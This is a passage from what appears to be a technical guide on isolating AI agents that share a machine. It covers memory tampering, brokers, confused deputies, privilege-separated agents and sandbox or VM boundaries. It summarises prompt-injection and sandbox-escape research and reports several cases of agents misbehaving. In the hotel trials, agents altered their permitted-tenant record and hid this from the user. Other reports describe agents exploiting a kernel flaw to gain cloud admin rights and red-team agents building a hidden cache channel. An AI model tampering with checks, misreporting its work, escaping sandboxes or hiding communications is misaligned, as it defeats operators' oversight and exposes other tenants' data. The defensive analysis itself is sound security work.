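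Docker fixed the flaw on 30 November 2026 in version 0.55.0, which enforces the approved destinations for each credential. The new version treats a credential with no approved destination as missing. An upgrade can't recover a key that has leaked, so PCQuest also advises developers to replace any key that may have been exposed.

Approvals are also part of an agent's state, and each one has to name a specific destination. "The coding agent may use client 1's GitHub key" is too vague if a later update can change where the agent sends the key.

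Keys can also leak when they are inside the sandbox. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* describes two flaws in the package-installing function of Amazon's software for running agents. Both let an attacker run commands in the sandbox through a specially written package name. Researchers at the security company BeyondTrust used this to read temporary credentials for Amazon's cloud services. This attack did not escape the microVM either. It worked only if the operator had given the sandbox such credentials, and the possible damage depended on what those credentials allowed.

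A placeholder would have kept the BeyondTrust researchers from reading a real credential, but it wouldn't have protected the key from the Docker flaw, where the proxy itself sent the key to the wrong place. Keys with narrow permissions limit the damage in both cases.

### Can the operating system recognise a harmful change?

Separation can stop the mail agent from changing the coding agent's memory, but the mail agent has to be able to update its own. The attacker can use that access to save a lasting instruction in the mail agent's memory. Chen and colleagues studied how far an operating system can prevent, detect or undo such changes.

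Suppose the mail agent adds a line to its memory file, either "Client 1 prefers short replies" or "Send a copy of every invoice to this address". The kernel can detect which account changed which file, the type of operation and the number of bytes added, but all of these could be the same for both lines.

Chen and colleagues write π(*x*) for the information about an operation *x* that a particular control uses. If *a* is an attack, *l* is a legitimate update and π(*a*) = π(*l*), the control must either allow both or block both. A control that also used the text or the agent's current task might distinguish them.

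The researchers built a small agent that stores its state in files, as OpenClaw does, and ran it on Linux under an ordinary account. They collected 55 attack runs. In 35, malicious text led the model to change its own state. In the other 20, the researchers used the agent's account to make changes directly, such as deleting files or altering permissions. They compared these with 60 normal runs covering coding, research, system administration and general assistance. The agent changed its own state in 32 of the normal runs.

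#### Prevention

The researchers first tried to protect one memory file against six kinds of change: overwriting it, adding to it, emptying it, replacing it with another file, deleting it, and restoring write permission before overwriting it. Making the file read-only stopped the first three. Making the superuser its owner as well stopped the agent from restoring write permission, but the agent could still replace or delete the file because it could write to the file's directory.

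Landlock, AppArmor and a setting that makes a file immutable each blocked all six changes, but they also blocked an update that the operator had approved. None of the controls both stopped every attack and let the agent update its memory.

#### Detection

Chen and colleagues then tested several programs and statistical methods that look for signs of an attack. Some could not assess every run, so the totals differ.

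| Method | Attacks flagged | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE, which compares files before and after a run | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco, which applies fixed rules to system activity | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE, which looks for unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN, which models links between processes and files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| Unusual size or timing of writes, judged by type of work | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
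| CART, a decision tree trained on features of writes | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

AIDE flagged exactly the 32 normal runs in which the agent changed its own state. It detected changes reliably but didn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. STIDE caught every attack but also flagged nearly every normal run, so its warnings would be useless.

CART had one of the two lowest false alarm rates, but it could assess only 23 of the 55 attacks and caught 15, about a quarter of the total. Flagging 3 of 60 normal runs would mean about 50 false alarms in 1,000 runs, though this estimate is rough because the 60 runs were three repetitions of 20 tasks.

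The researchers also tried to trace each change to its origin. In all 21 attack runs and 21 matching normal runs, they identified the changed file and attributed the change to the agent. This is useful for an investigation, but it doesn't distinguish attacks from normal updates, because the agent made the change in both cases.

#### Recovery

When the agent's own account could write to the backups, an attacker could destroy them along with the original files. Backups under a separate account survived, and researchers used protected backups to undo all eight attacks they tried.

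Restoring a backup also removes legitimate changes made after the backup was taken. A typical normal session changed one item of the agent's state, such as a file, but the average ranged from 0.15 to 2.09 items depending on the type of work. Someone also has to work out when the attack began, since a recent backup may already contain the malicious note.

#### Separating the parts of an agent's state

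The exact rates might differ for other agents, and the prevention tests covered only one file. But the basic difficulty will arise wherever an agent makes both legitimate and harmful changes through the same account and a control can't be based on what the changes mean.

Chen and colleagues suggest making updates to an agent's state a separate operation, for example by sending them through a trusted process or allowing them only at certain times. They also suggest different permissions for different parts of the state, which client 1 could set up with ordinary accounts. The mail agent must add memory notes, but it rarely needs to change its own rules, settings or schedule. The operator can keep those in a directory the agent can read but not write to, and back up the memory under another account. The attacker could still plant a false note, but couldn't loosen the agent's settings or add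 a recurring task.

### Removing an agent

David and Gervais write that when a job ends, MAPTA stops and removes the job's container, deletes its credentials and keeps only the evidence and minimal logs. An agent that has run for months leaves more behind, and some of it is outside its container.

The operator should first stop the agent's processes and delete its scheduled tasks, because either could recreate files during the clean-up. The operator should then cancel the agent's credentials with the services that issued them, since an attacker may have copied them. The operator also has to delete the proxy's stored keys, allowlist entries and approvals for that agent, or a later agent with the same name may inherit them.

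The operator should delete the workspace, conversation transcripts, memory notes and private caches, along with baselines, snapshots and backups, which are easy to miss. If client 1 saved a password in the project and later deleted it, an old copy-on-write snapshot may still contain it, because the file system keeps blocks that any clone or snapshot uses. The operator should also check what the agent wrote to shared folders, such as a common skill store, because removing its container won't undo those changes. The operator should delete the user account last, once it owns no files, so that a new agent with the same UID can't inherit them.

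Some logs should remain, especially after an attack. They belong under an account that no agent can write to, with passwords removed and a date for deletion. The old memory notes may also help investigators, but client 1 shouldn't copy them unchecked into a replacement mail agent, because they may still contain the attacker's instructions.

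## How can separated agents work together without undoing the separation?

Client 1's customers report bugs by email. The mail agent receives the reports and the coding agent fixes the bugs, so the two agents need a way to communicate. An attacker who controls the mail agent can send the coding agent a message that looks like a bug report but includes an instruction to add a hidden login to the program. File permissions and firewall rules don't stop this, because the mail agent is allowed to send messages to the coding agent.

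The simplest channel is a folder that both agents can write to, but either agent may be able to alter or delete what the other leaves there. A broker gives the operator more control. It is a trusted process that carries out limited requests for agents that lack the access themselves, as OpenSSH's monitor does for its child process. The mail agent sends a message to the broker, which decides whether to deliver it and which sender's name to put on it.

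### A socket for each agent

A broker's safety depends on who can connect to it, how it identifies them, which requests it accepts and what it records. hyperhive handles the first two by giving each agent a separate socket, mounted only in that agent's container. hyperhive's *Conventions* explains that callers therefore need no passwords or tokens.

Any program in the container can use the socket, including one the attacker wrote. hyperhive allows this because it draws the boundary around the container. By default, an agent even has superuser rights inside its own container.

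One kind of request lets the caller choose the sender's name. Background programs use it to wake their agent, giving a label such as "new chat message" as the sender. A malicious program could give a false label, but its message can go only to the agent whose container it runs in. If the caller could also choose the recipient, the mail agent could send the coding agent a message that appeared to come from client 1.

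The broker's other requests fall into groups. By default, an ordinary agent can exchange messages, ask and answer questions, set reminders and look up another agent's status. Requests to restart agents, change configuration or read logs belong to privileged groups, which the operator assigns. hyperhive stores these assignments outside the agents' configuration files because a manager agent can submit changes to those files and could otherwise give itself any tool.

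The broker also rejects an answer unless it comes from the agent or person the question was addressed to, or from the operator. For example, if the coding agent asks client 1 whether to install a package, the mail agent can't answer in client 1's place.

An agent can also send a message to every running agent at once. This is convenient when all the agents work for one operator, but on the example machine it would let the attacker put text into the bookkeeping agent's context. Client 1 and client 2 would need separate brokers, or a broker that delivers messages only within one client's group.

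The broker records each message's recipient, when it was delivered, and when the agent finished handling it. If an agent crashes before finishing, the broker delivers the message again with a warning that the agent may already have handled it. These records are mainly for reliable delivery, but after an attack they can also help an investigator find out which agents received a malicious message.

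A broker reads input from every agent, so it should have few rights. hyperhive's broker runs in a service with an ordinary account. A small, separate helper has superuser rights and accepts only a fixed list of requests from that service, such as starting a container or setting its resource limits. The helper checks every container name against a list of permitted names. One request reloads the host's web server, and the name of that service is built into the helper. If the caller could choose the name, an attacker who took over the broker could use the helper against any service on the host.

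### Sharing within an organisation or a chat room

Agents in Zhao's Aegis OS communicate through a message bus and a shared data store, both scoped by organisation. If client 1 and client 2 are separate organisations, the mail agent should have no route to the bookkeeping agent through the bus or the store.

But the mail agent and the coding agent belong to the same organisation, so this boundary doesn't separate them. A false note that the attacker leaves in the shared store could also outlast the mail agent. Client 1 could register the two agents as separate organisations, but then they couldn't use the bus to work together.

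A chat server can also connect separated agents. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) ran three agents (OpenClaw, PicoClaw and Hermes Agent), each in its own gVisor sandbox. Each agent had its own account on a private server for Matrix, an open chat system, and the agents communicated in a shared room there. The chat server and the server that ran the agents' models were also in gVisor sandboxes.

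A shared chat room separates the agents' identities but not what they read. Each agent's identity is its chat account, which it proves with a password or an access token. A hijacked agent can post only under its own name unless it learns another agent's password, but it can read what the others write in the room and address all of them at once.

Whether the separation holds depends largely on whose messages each agent accepts. Perot and Chen set up Hermes Agent to accept messages only from the human administrator's account, but their OpenClaw agent joined any room it was invited to and accepted direct messages from anyone. They chose the looser settings to keep the demonstration simple and warn against using them in a real deployment.

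One incident in the demonstration involved no attacker. OpenClaw's web interface couldn't display a screenshot the agent had taken, so the agent uploaded it to an image-hosting site and replied with the link. The screenshot showed gVisor's public home page, so the upload did no harm. If it had shown client 2's ledger, the agent would have leaked the ledger without leaving its sandbox.

Perot and Chen call their set-up contrived and did not test it against attacks. They describe gVisor as "necessary, but not sufficient" because it doesn't decide what an agent may do. They recommend keeping credentials and the software that makes those decisions outside the agent's sandbox, where the agent can't change them. In their own demonstration, however, the OpenClaw agent's chat password is in a configuration file that its container can read.

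### The confused deputy

Suppose both clients' accounts are in one database, which the agents query through a shared tool. The mail agent can't open client 2's ledger or connect to the database, but the tool can read everything in it because it serves both clients. The attacker gets the mail agent to request client 2's invoices from the tool. If the tool supplies them, it is a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. The kernel doesn't block the read, because the tool is allowed to read the ledger.

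The hyperhive dashboard shows files from the agents' folders to the operator. An agent could place a link in its own folder to another agent's private file, so the dashboard does not follow links inside those folders and shows only files that every account on the machine may read.

An agent can be a confused deputy too, when injected text makes it misuse its legitimate rights. hyperhive's developers consider this the realistic attack and respond by limiting those rights. For example, each agent's key for the internal code repository works only for that agent's account. But hyperhive doesn't restrict external keys, so if an operator gives an agent a GitHub key with broad permissions, the agent gets all of them.

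The usual way to protect a shared tool is to check each request. The mail agent has to name the client whose invoices it is requesting, and the tool compares that name with the clients the agent's credential covers. If the credential covers only client 1, the tool refuses a request for client 2's invoices.

This check is less useful when one credential covers several tenants. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, studied hotel management software in which each hotel is a tenant and some users manage several hotels. Suppose such a user's agent is working on one hotel and reads a guest's note that tells it to fetch another hotel's bookings. The check passes, because the user may see both. Baig and colleagues describe the exposed data this way:

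Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), for every tenant t in E(p)

Here *p* is the user, *E(p)* is the set of tenants that the user's credential covers, and *Rows(t)* is the data of tenant *t*. A single successful injection can expose the data of every tenant in *E(p)*, whichever hotel the user was working on.

The term "stochastic deputy" describes an agent that has more authority than the current request needs, makes choices that vary from run to run, and receives instructions and data through the same text. Testing can estimate how often such an agent chooses wrongly, but can't prove that it never will.

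### Taking the tenant's name out of the request

Baig and colleagues don't let the agent choose the tenant. The agent calls `get_reservations(limit)`, where `limit` is the number of results, instead of `get_reservations(hotel_id, limit)`. The server takes the hotel from a signed credential and ignores any identity the agent claims elsewhere in the request. The agent can't alter the credential without invalidating the signature.

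A layer below the tool adds the restriction to every database query, so a programmer who writes a new tool can't forget it. The restriction also has to cover every table that a query combines. In the hotel system, a booking at one hotel can refer to a customer record that another hotel created. In the worst case found, 15.72% of one table's rows contained such a reference, so filtering only the bookings would have revealed guests' names and contact details across hotels.

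On the example machine, the shared tool could offer `list_invoices(month)` and give each agent its own socket. A request through the mail agent's socket would return only client 1's invoices. An attacker controlling the mail agent could choose the month but not the client, because the request has no client field.

Baig and colleagues tested the idea in 373 trials with eight model configurations. The agent's credential covered three hotels, but its task concerned only one. In some trials, the user gave a plausible reason to fetch another hotel's figures, such as preparing a comparison. The researchers judged the outcome from the server's log, not from the agent's account.

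| Version of the tool | Trials with a plausible request | Trials in which the agent visibly tried | Trials that revealed another hotel's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel named in the request and checked | 41 | 26 | 26 |
| No hotel in the request | 56 | 24 | 12, none through the tool |
| Hotel named and checked, and the model told to stay with one hotel | 33 | 0 | 0 |

With the conventional check, the tool served all 26 attempts. It is debatable whether these count as breaches, because the user had a right to see all three hotels and the comparison could have been genuine. But they do confirm that the check can't restrict an agent to one hotel. Removing the field would do that, but a user who wants a comparison would then need another way to get it.

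The 12 disclosures in the second row happened because the test software recorded each agent's permitted hotel in a file that some agents could change. In each of these trials, the agent altered or replaced the record, used the tool normally, and didn't mention the change in its answer to the user. Removing the tenant's name therefore helps only if the agent can't write to whatever replaces it. In a real system, a signed credential, or a socket that only one agent can reach, would prevent this tampering.

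The instruction in the third row worked well. Anthropic's Claude fetched the other hotel's data in all 18 trials without it and in none of 18 with it. But the researchers tried the instruction only on Claude and three versions of GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.6 had refused these requests even without it. With 33 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 10%.

The models also differed greatly in how often they followed openly malicious instructions with the conventional tool. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed them in 27 of 36 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 18 of 36, while Claude and GPT-5.6 never did. No malicious instruction succeeded when the tool lacked the hotel field, but the researchers ran those trials only with Claude and GPT-5.6, which had also resisted with the conventional tool. The better argument for the design is that an agent has no way to express the malicious request through a tool without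 that field.

The evidence from the working hotel system is narrower. Its server rejected all seven kinds of missing, altered or unsigned credential in the researchers' test, but they didn't send a valid one, so a server that rejected everything would also have passed. The system also uses the weaker of the two designs they describe. One part of the application limits which hotels' data each query can read, but the application's database account can still read every row, so code that bypasses that part can read every hotel's data. In the stronger design, the database itself enforces the limit, but the researchers tried this only on a local copy.

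The formal goal is also more modest than the experiment suggests, because it confines an agent to all the tenants its credential covers rather than to the one it is working on. An operator who wants the narrower limit has to issue a credential that covers only that tenant.

Baig and colleagues met two practical problems that would affect any broker. Servers often reuse a database connection to save time, and a reused connection may still be set to the previous caller's tenant. The next caller would then get that tenant's data, and the log would show nothing unusual. To avoid this, they open a new connection for each request. Opening one took 638 milliseconds on their network, about 21 times as long as a typical query.

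The other problem is that the log can identify the wrong caller. During the tests, some agents used a record that belonged to another trial, and the log attributed their actions to that trial. If a log identifies callers only by their credential, it will attribute requests made with a borrowed or stolen credential to its owner. The broker should also record which socket or account each request came from.

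### One agent reads, another acts

A broker can verify that a message came from the mail agent and that the mail agent is allowed to send it, but the text can still be malicious. One defense is to have an agent without dangerous tools read the untrusted text, and to keep the original text from the agent that has those tools.

Cheng and Tsao (2026) tested this in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, using attacks from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft contest in which participants wrote emails to trick an assistant into sending unauthorised messages. Of 22,899 different attacks that had worked in the contest, 649 (2.83%) also worked on a single OpenClaw agent running the model gpt-5-mini. Cheng and Tsao then used those 649 to test their defences.

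In the divided version, a reader agent opens the emails, and its only tool stores a summary. An actor agent can retrieve the summary and send email, but can't open the original messages. In the full design, the summary also has fixed fields for the sender, the subject, a summary of the text and any actions requested.

| Design | Successful attacks out of 649 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 649 | 100% |
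| One agent with structured summaries | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents with free-form summaries | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents with structured summaries | 0 | 0% |

The 100% follows from the choice of attacks. A model may respond differently each time, so some of these attacks would probably have failed on a second attempt even without a defence. This variation can hardly explain a fall from 649 to 2, so the difference between one agent and two is convincing for attacks of this kind.

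But the reader didn't remove the attacks. In the full design, 63.7% of the injections reached its summaries in some form, which would be about 413 of the 649. The actor received those summaries and didn't act on the malicious content. A simple program searched the summaries for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and phrases common in injections, but it only recorded what it found and let every summary through, so it doesn't explain why no attack succeeded.

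Cheng and Tsao call their defence structural and claim that it holds however convincing an attack is. This is true of the reader, which has no tool for sending email, but the actor has that tool and still reads text that an attacker may have influenced, so part of the protection depends on how the actor's model behaves. The contest's participants had written their attacks for a single agent. Nobody tried to write an email that would still persuade the actor after being summarised, and Cheng and Tsao acknowledge that such an attack might work.

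The experiment also didn't measure how well the two agents do their job. An actor that never sent any email would have achieved the same 0%. The design certainly gives up some detail, because the actor can't check the original wording or notice something the reader left out. Using the search program to block summaries could be a bigger drawback, because ordinary business mail often contains email addresses, for example when a customer asks client 1 to send an invoice to a colleague, and the program would flag those summaries too.

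### Passing only restricted types of data

In the example, the attacker fully controls the mail agent, so he can write any summary he likes. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* addresses this by banning free text between a quarantined agent, which reads the untrusted material, and a privileged agent, which chooses the actions. The quarantined agent can pass the privileged agent only whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list that the designer fixed in advance. It can send several values at once, but the designer limits how many, because a long enough series of numbers could encode text.

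The quarantined agent can also supply text that the privileged agent can copy but not read. In one of the three systems the researchers built, an assistant arranges meetings by email. The privileged agent receives only a list of possible time slots, and it copies the meeting description into the calendar without reading it. But if the agent reads the calendar for its next task, any text an attacker put in the description would enter its context, so the calendar would have to mark such descriptions as untrusted.

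Another of the systems fixes bugs, so client 1 could use its design. The quarantined agent reads the bug report and explores a copy of the program. It then passes on a bug type from a fixed list, the likely size of the repair, and the places to look, given as file and line numbers. A planning agent that has never seen the report uses this information to write three repair plans. A judge that has seen the report picks one, but can return only the plan's number. The privileged agent then carries out the plan on a clean copy of the program.

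Restricting what the agents may write to each other is useful only if the privileged agent also works on a clean copy of the files, which the operating system keeps separate from the quarantined agent's files. Otherwise, the quarantined agent could leave instructions in a file that the privileged agent would later open.

The design was meant to stop injected instructions, and no attack succeeded in the researchers' tests of all three systems. It was not meant to stop false information, so an attacker who controls the mail agent can still direct the coding agent to the wrong file or have the judge pick the worst of the three plans. He can't tell the coding agent to add a hidden login. The third system, a shopping assistant, converts each product review into two scores from 0 to 10. The privileged agent uses the median of each score across reviews, so one false review usually has little influence.

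Sending the coding agent only permitted values is less useful than sending it a written summary. A customer's report might include the exact error message and the steps that cause it, but the coding agent gets neither. If the quarantined agent picks the wrong lines, the coding agent has little other information to work from. Someone also has to design the permitted values for each kind of task, and a request that nobody foresaw won't fit them.

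Three of the researchers later tried to recover some of this usefulness. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) write in *Twin Agent* that systems with restricted data types often work much less well than unprotected agents and need a lot of manual design. In their alternative, one agent reads the untrusted material and follows everything the privileged agent has done so far. Before each step, it can send the privileged agent a short hint in ordinary language with whatever that agent needs next. The software cuts off or blocks hints above a fixed length and blocks any that a detector identifies as an injection.

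Hu and colleagues report that this design preserved usefulness and prevented attacks in tests on bug fixing and office tasks. Unlike a ban on free text, the design assumes that short injections rarely work on the strongest current models. That may be true now, but a new model or a clever short attack could change it.

For client 1, restricted data is safer than a written summary between the mail agent and the coding agent, because an attacker who got a hidden login into the program could do lasting damage. A written summary may be enough where the receiving agent can do little harm, for example if it only sorts messages into folders.

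### A person at the last step

None of these designs can guarantee that the coding agent's repair is correct, so client 1 should have someone review it before it goes into the program. On hyperhive's internal code repository, an agent can submit changes but can't add them to the protected version without approval from a team of human operators. Agents can't change this rule or create a repository without it. Hyperhive doesn't set up this protection for code on GitHub, so the operator has to configure it there or rely on the agent not to merge its own work.

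## What do separate containers still share, and when is a virtual machine needed?

File permissions, namespaces, firewall rules and Unix sockets all depend on the host's kernel. Containers on one machine share that kernel, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in it from the mail agent's container may reach every other container. The containers also share the processor, memory and disk, so one agent can slow down, crash or spy on another without breaking any of the kernel's rules.

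### One kernel for every container

When the mail agent's process makes a system call, the kernel runs code for it with full control of the machine, using values the process supplied. If that code mishandles an unusual value, an attacker who controls the process may be able to change the kernel's records, including the one that holds the process's UID. The attacker can then become superuser on the host and open client 2's ledgers, even if the agents have separate UID ranges.

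An attacker inside a container can exploit only the kernel flaws reachable from it. A seccomp filter puts some of these out of reach. But an agent that runs ordinary programs has to open files, start processes, use memory and connect to a network, so the filter has to leave large parts of the kernel reachable.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July, OpenAI's agents found a recently disclosed vulnerability in a Linux machine that their test environment ran on. They used it to become superuser, moved on to connected systems, and eventually gained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. A flaw is especially dangerous after it is disclosed and before an administrator installs the fix. On a host with containers, one kernel update protects every agent, but it usually requires a restart that interrupts them all.

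On SandboxEscapeBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released in March 2026, frontier models reliably escaped containers with common configuration mistakes and sometimes exploited known flaws, but none managed the hardest escapes, according to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*

### gVisor

gVisor puts a second kernel between an agent and the host's kernel. This second kernel is an ordinary program without the host kernel's special rights. A system call then goes through these steps:

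1. The mail agent's program makes a system call, for example to list the running processes.
2. gVisor intercepts the call before the host's kernel carries it out.
3. gVisor's kernel works out the answer from its own records of the sandbox's files, processes and connections.
4. If it needs something from the real machine, such as more memory, it asks the host's kernel, using a much smaller set of system calls.

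To reach the bookkeeping agent, an attacker must first exploit a flaw in gVisor. This gives him control of the mail agent's gVisor process, which has few rights. He must then exploit a flaw in the host's kernel through the few system calls that process can still make.

In Perot and Chen's demonstration, the OpenClaw container runs as superuser. They consider this safe because the superuser in a gVisor sandbox does not have superuser rights on the host. They also gave Hermes Agent its own Docker service, in a separate gVisor sandbox with all capabilities. An attacker who takes over this Docker service controls only that sandbox, not the host.

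The demonstration also makes an exception to gVisor's protection. The server that runs the models needs graphics cards, so Perot and Chen let gVisor pass requests to the host's graphics driver. The driver is part of the host's kernel, so a flaw in it could let an attacker bypass gVisor. Client 1's agents wouldn't need this exception if they reached their models over the network.

gVisor makes each system call slower, which matters most for programs that make many of them, such as the build tools a coding agent runs. It also doesn't behave exactly like Linux. Perot and Chen had to give the parts of a web crawler fixed network addresses because Docker's usual way of looking up their names didn't work with gVisor. Someone has to find such problems, write the workarounds and check them after each update.

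### Virtual machines

A virtual machine's own kernel, called the guest kernel, handles the agent's system calls. The host takes over only for certain operations, such as those that need a real device. On a Linux host, a part of the kernel called KVM uses processor features to switch between guest and host. A separate program, the virtual machine monitor, imitates devices such as a disk and a network card. For example, when the guest saves a file to its disk, the monitor writes the data to a file on the host.

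An attacker who takes over the guest kernel controls everything in that virtual machine but has not yet reached the host. Getting that far requires a flaw in KVM, the monitor, or one of the monitor's emulated devices. A flaw in KVM could give the attacker control of the host kernel and every virtual machine on the host. An attacker who exploits the monitor gets only the monitor's rights, so the operator should run each client's monitor under a separate, restricted account.

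A full virtual machine usually imitates many devices, sometimes including a screen and a keyboard. A microVM imitates only a few, which leaves an attacker less code to search for flaws and lets the machine start faster. In a July 2026 talk reported by The Stack, a technology news site, Abhishek Bhardwaj of OpenAI argued that microVMs are clearly better than containers or gVisor for running agents' untrusted code. He worried about overzealous agents as well as attackers, because an agent might exploit a kernel flaw just to finish its task.

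Operators of virtual machines have more software to update: the host's kernel, the monitor and the guest's own system. The monitors have flaws too. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had disclosed and fixed vulnerabilities in several virtual machine products, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

### What each boundary costs

Wang and Zheng list approximate start-up times of 100 milliseconds for Firecracker (a widely used microVM), 200 for gVisor and 300 for rootless Docker. They did not measure Firecracker or gVisor themselves. Their gVisor figure is also odd because it is lower than Docker's, even though operators often start gVisor through Docker, as Perot and Chen did. The figures may cover different amounts of set-up. The differences don't matter for a mail agent that runs for months, but they add up if a coding agent gets a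 new sandbox for every command.

Virtual machines slow down some work only slightly. Nagashima cites one study in which KVM reached 95.9% of the speed of bare hardware when compiling the Linux kernel, and another that found a 6% overhead on a set of scientific calculations. In Wang and Zheng's own test, a Redis database in a Docker container handled about 76% as many requests as it did outside the container. These results don't show that virtual machines are faster than containers, because compiling mainly uses the processor, while the Redis test sent many small requests over a network connection.

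Memory use is often the bigger drawback of virtual machines. Each one keeps its own kernel and system programs in memory, and the operator has to decide how much memory it may use. Containers draw on one shared pool of memory.

| Boundary | What must fail before the mail agent reaches the bookkeeping agent | Start-up | Memory | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containers | The host's kernel | About 300 ms | Little beyond the agent's own programs | One kernel and the images |
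| gVisor | gVisor, then the host's kernel | About 200 ms | A small extra kernel for each sandbox | Also gVisor updates and workarounds |
| MicroVM | KVM, or the monitor and then the restrictions on it | About 100 ms | A guest kernel and a few system programs | Also the monitor and the guest's system |
| Full virtual machine | The same parts, usually with more imitated devices | Longer, because a whole operating system starts | A whole operating system | A whole operating system for each machine |
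| Separate computer | A network service, or a login that works on both computers | None if it stays on | A whole computer's | A second computer |

The table assumes correct settings. Even without any of these failures, a shared writable folder or a password that works for both clients can connect the agents.

### Nagashima's comparison

Nagashima compares similar options for a small research group whose coding agents need broad rights. He considers each boundary separately from what an agent can do inside it, and doesn't rank the options by security.

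| Choice | What the agent can do | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account | Whatever the account permits, without sudo | Almost no set-up | An administrator has to make system changes |
| Container | Depends on its user, capabilities and folders | Light, with familiar tools | A wrong setting can expose the host |
| KVM virtual machine | Anything inside the guest, as superuser | A full system that is easy to replace | Memory, start-up time and upkeep |
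| Dedicated computer | Anything on that computer | Full speed and no host to escape to | It takes up a whole machine |

A virtual machine lets an agent work as superuser while the user keeps control of the host. Several projects can share one computer, and the user can replace a damaged virtual machine from the host. On a dedicated computer, recovery also has to start from outside the installed operating system, for example from a separate disk, because the user can't rely on a compromised system to repair itself.

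His software, KVM-Agent, leaves out shared folders, the host's container sockets and direct access to physical devices, which are common conveniences that could let an agent reach the host. It keeps a shared clipboard because users need to copy login links from the guest to a trusted browser. This means the guest may be able to read whatever the user copies on the host. On the example machine, an administrator who copied client 2's bank password could expose it to client 1's agents.

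The virtual machine also doesn't protect its own contents from an attacker who gains superuser rights in the guest. That attacker can steal access tokens, falsify logs and turn off the guest's firewall, so network rules have to be on the host to survive a takeover. Nagashima accepts that an attacker could steal a project's code this way and recommends the design for research where keeping source code secret isn't a priority. He also recommends at least one virtual machine per project, but the software doesn't enforce this.

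The comparison rests on reasoning rather than testing. Nagashima's group has used KVM-Agent in four projects and found the work manageable, but he has not yet measured its speed or how well its controls hold after an attacker takes over a guest, and leaves both to future work. He aimed to protect a researcher's computer from the researcher's own agents. Two clients who distrust each other need the same boundary, but they also need someone to check that their machines share no folders, networks or credentials.

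Some projects use mathematical proofs to reduce the chance of flaws in the isolation software. Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine has formal assurance for specified parts of virtual machine management, and the small seL4 kernel has computer-checked proofs. Such proofs hold only under stated assumptions, so they don't rule out every attack on a real machine.

### Competition for processor time, memory and disk

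A container or virtual machine can keep client 2's ledgers secret and still leave the bookkeeping agent without enough memory to work. Agents slow down when they need more processor time than the machine has, but a memory shortage usually causes something to fail.

An early version of OpenHands, an open-source system for coding agents, ran its agents' tools in Docker containers. When several users shared an installation, one user's heavy work could still exhaust a container's resources and crash other agents, according to *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). This can happen without malice, as in the paper's example of an agent that visits many web pages and produces oversized screenshots. The redesigned version runs agents and their tools in one process by default and makes sandboxes optional, so an operator with several tenants has to turn isolation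 on.

*ToolSched* (Zou, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such competition. It gave agents 75 command-line tasks on a computer with eight processor cores and only 4 GB of memory, and compared three ways of running them.

| Method | Tasks completed | Total time | Commands per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything at once | 64 of 75 | 3,392 s | 0.462 |
| Reserve each task's peak needs in advance | 75 of 75 | 6,837 s | 0.285 |
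| ToolSched | 75 of 75 | 3,254 s | 0.598 |

Without scheduling, 11 tasks failed because the agents competed for resources, yet the tasks that succeeded used only about 15% of the memory on average. An agent may need almost no memory to move a file and a lot a minute later to compile a program, so a machine can run out of memory even if its average use is low.

ToolSched delays commands until there is room for them. This rarely bothers an agent, because a command that waits looks the same to it as one that runs slowly. With each command, the agent estimates the memory, processor time and disk traffic it needs. ToolSched corrects the estimate using the last 256 commands:

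corrected estimate = agent's estimate × typical value of (actual peak ÷ estimate)

The "typical value" is a geometric mean, a kind of average suited to ratios. If commands have typically used a quarter of what agents asked for, a request for 800 MB counts as 200 MB. This correction cut the average error in memory estimates from 420 MB to 43 MB. ToolSched starts a command only if its corrected estimate fits in the remaining memory. If memory runs out anyway, ToolSched stops the container that has most exceeded its estimate for the time it has been running, restores that container's files if necessary, and puts the command back in the queue. It restored files after 9 of 1,946 commands.

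ToolSched handled 29% more commands per second than the unscheduled run. Most of that gain comes from tasks that would otherwise have failed, since total time fell by only 4%. The size of the problem also depends on the set-up, and starting 75 tasks together on 4 GB is far more crowded than running three agents. Zou and colleagues have not yet added statistics from repeated runs.

ToolSched suits a team whose members trust each other. Its rules don't guarantee any agent a share of the machine, so the hijacked mail agent could keep the bookkeeping agent waiting by running commands that really need most of the memory. Two clients need fixed limits that an agent can't exceed, such as cgroup limits or the memory size of a virtual machine. Such limits can slow the work, though. Reserving each task's peak needs took about twice as long as using ToolSched, because memory sat idle whenever a task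 didn't need it.

Virtual machines on the same host can still compete for resources. KVM-Agent limits each guest's memory, processors and disk size, but it has no comprehensive limits on disk or network traffic. Its virtual disks take up space on the host only as the guests fill them. If the operator promises the guests more space than the host has, client 1's agents can fill the real disk without exceeding their own limit. Client 2's virtual machine may then be unable to save anything.

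### Leaks through timing

Shared hardware can also leak information. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, and programs in different virtual machines may share parts of it. One program's activity affects how quickly another can read its own data, so a program can time its own reads to learn something about the other without opening any of its files. Disks and processors can leak information in a similar way, because a task takes longer while another program is using them.

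Such a leak can be used in two ways. In a covert channel, two programs cooperate, one creating delays in an agreed pattern and the other measuring them. In a side-channel attack, an attacker tries to work out a secret, such as an encryption key, from the normal behaviour of a program that isn't cooperating. Covert channels are generally easier to build. In 2017, researchers demonstrated one between two of Amazon's rented virtual machines that was fast enough for a remote login session, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026).

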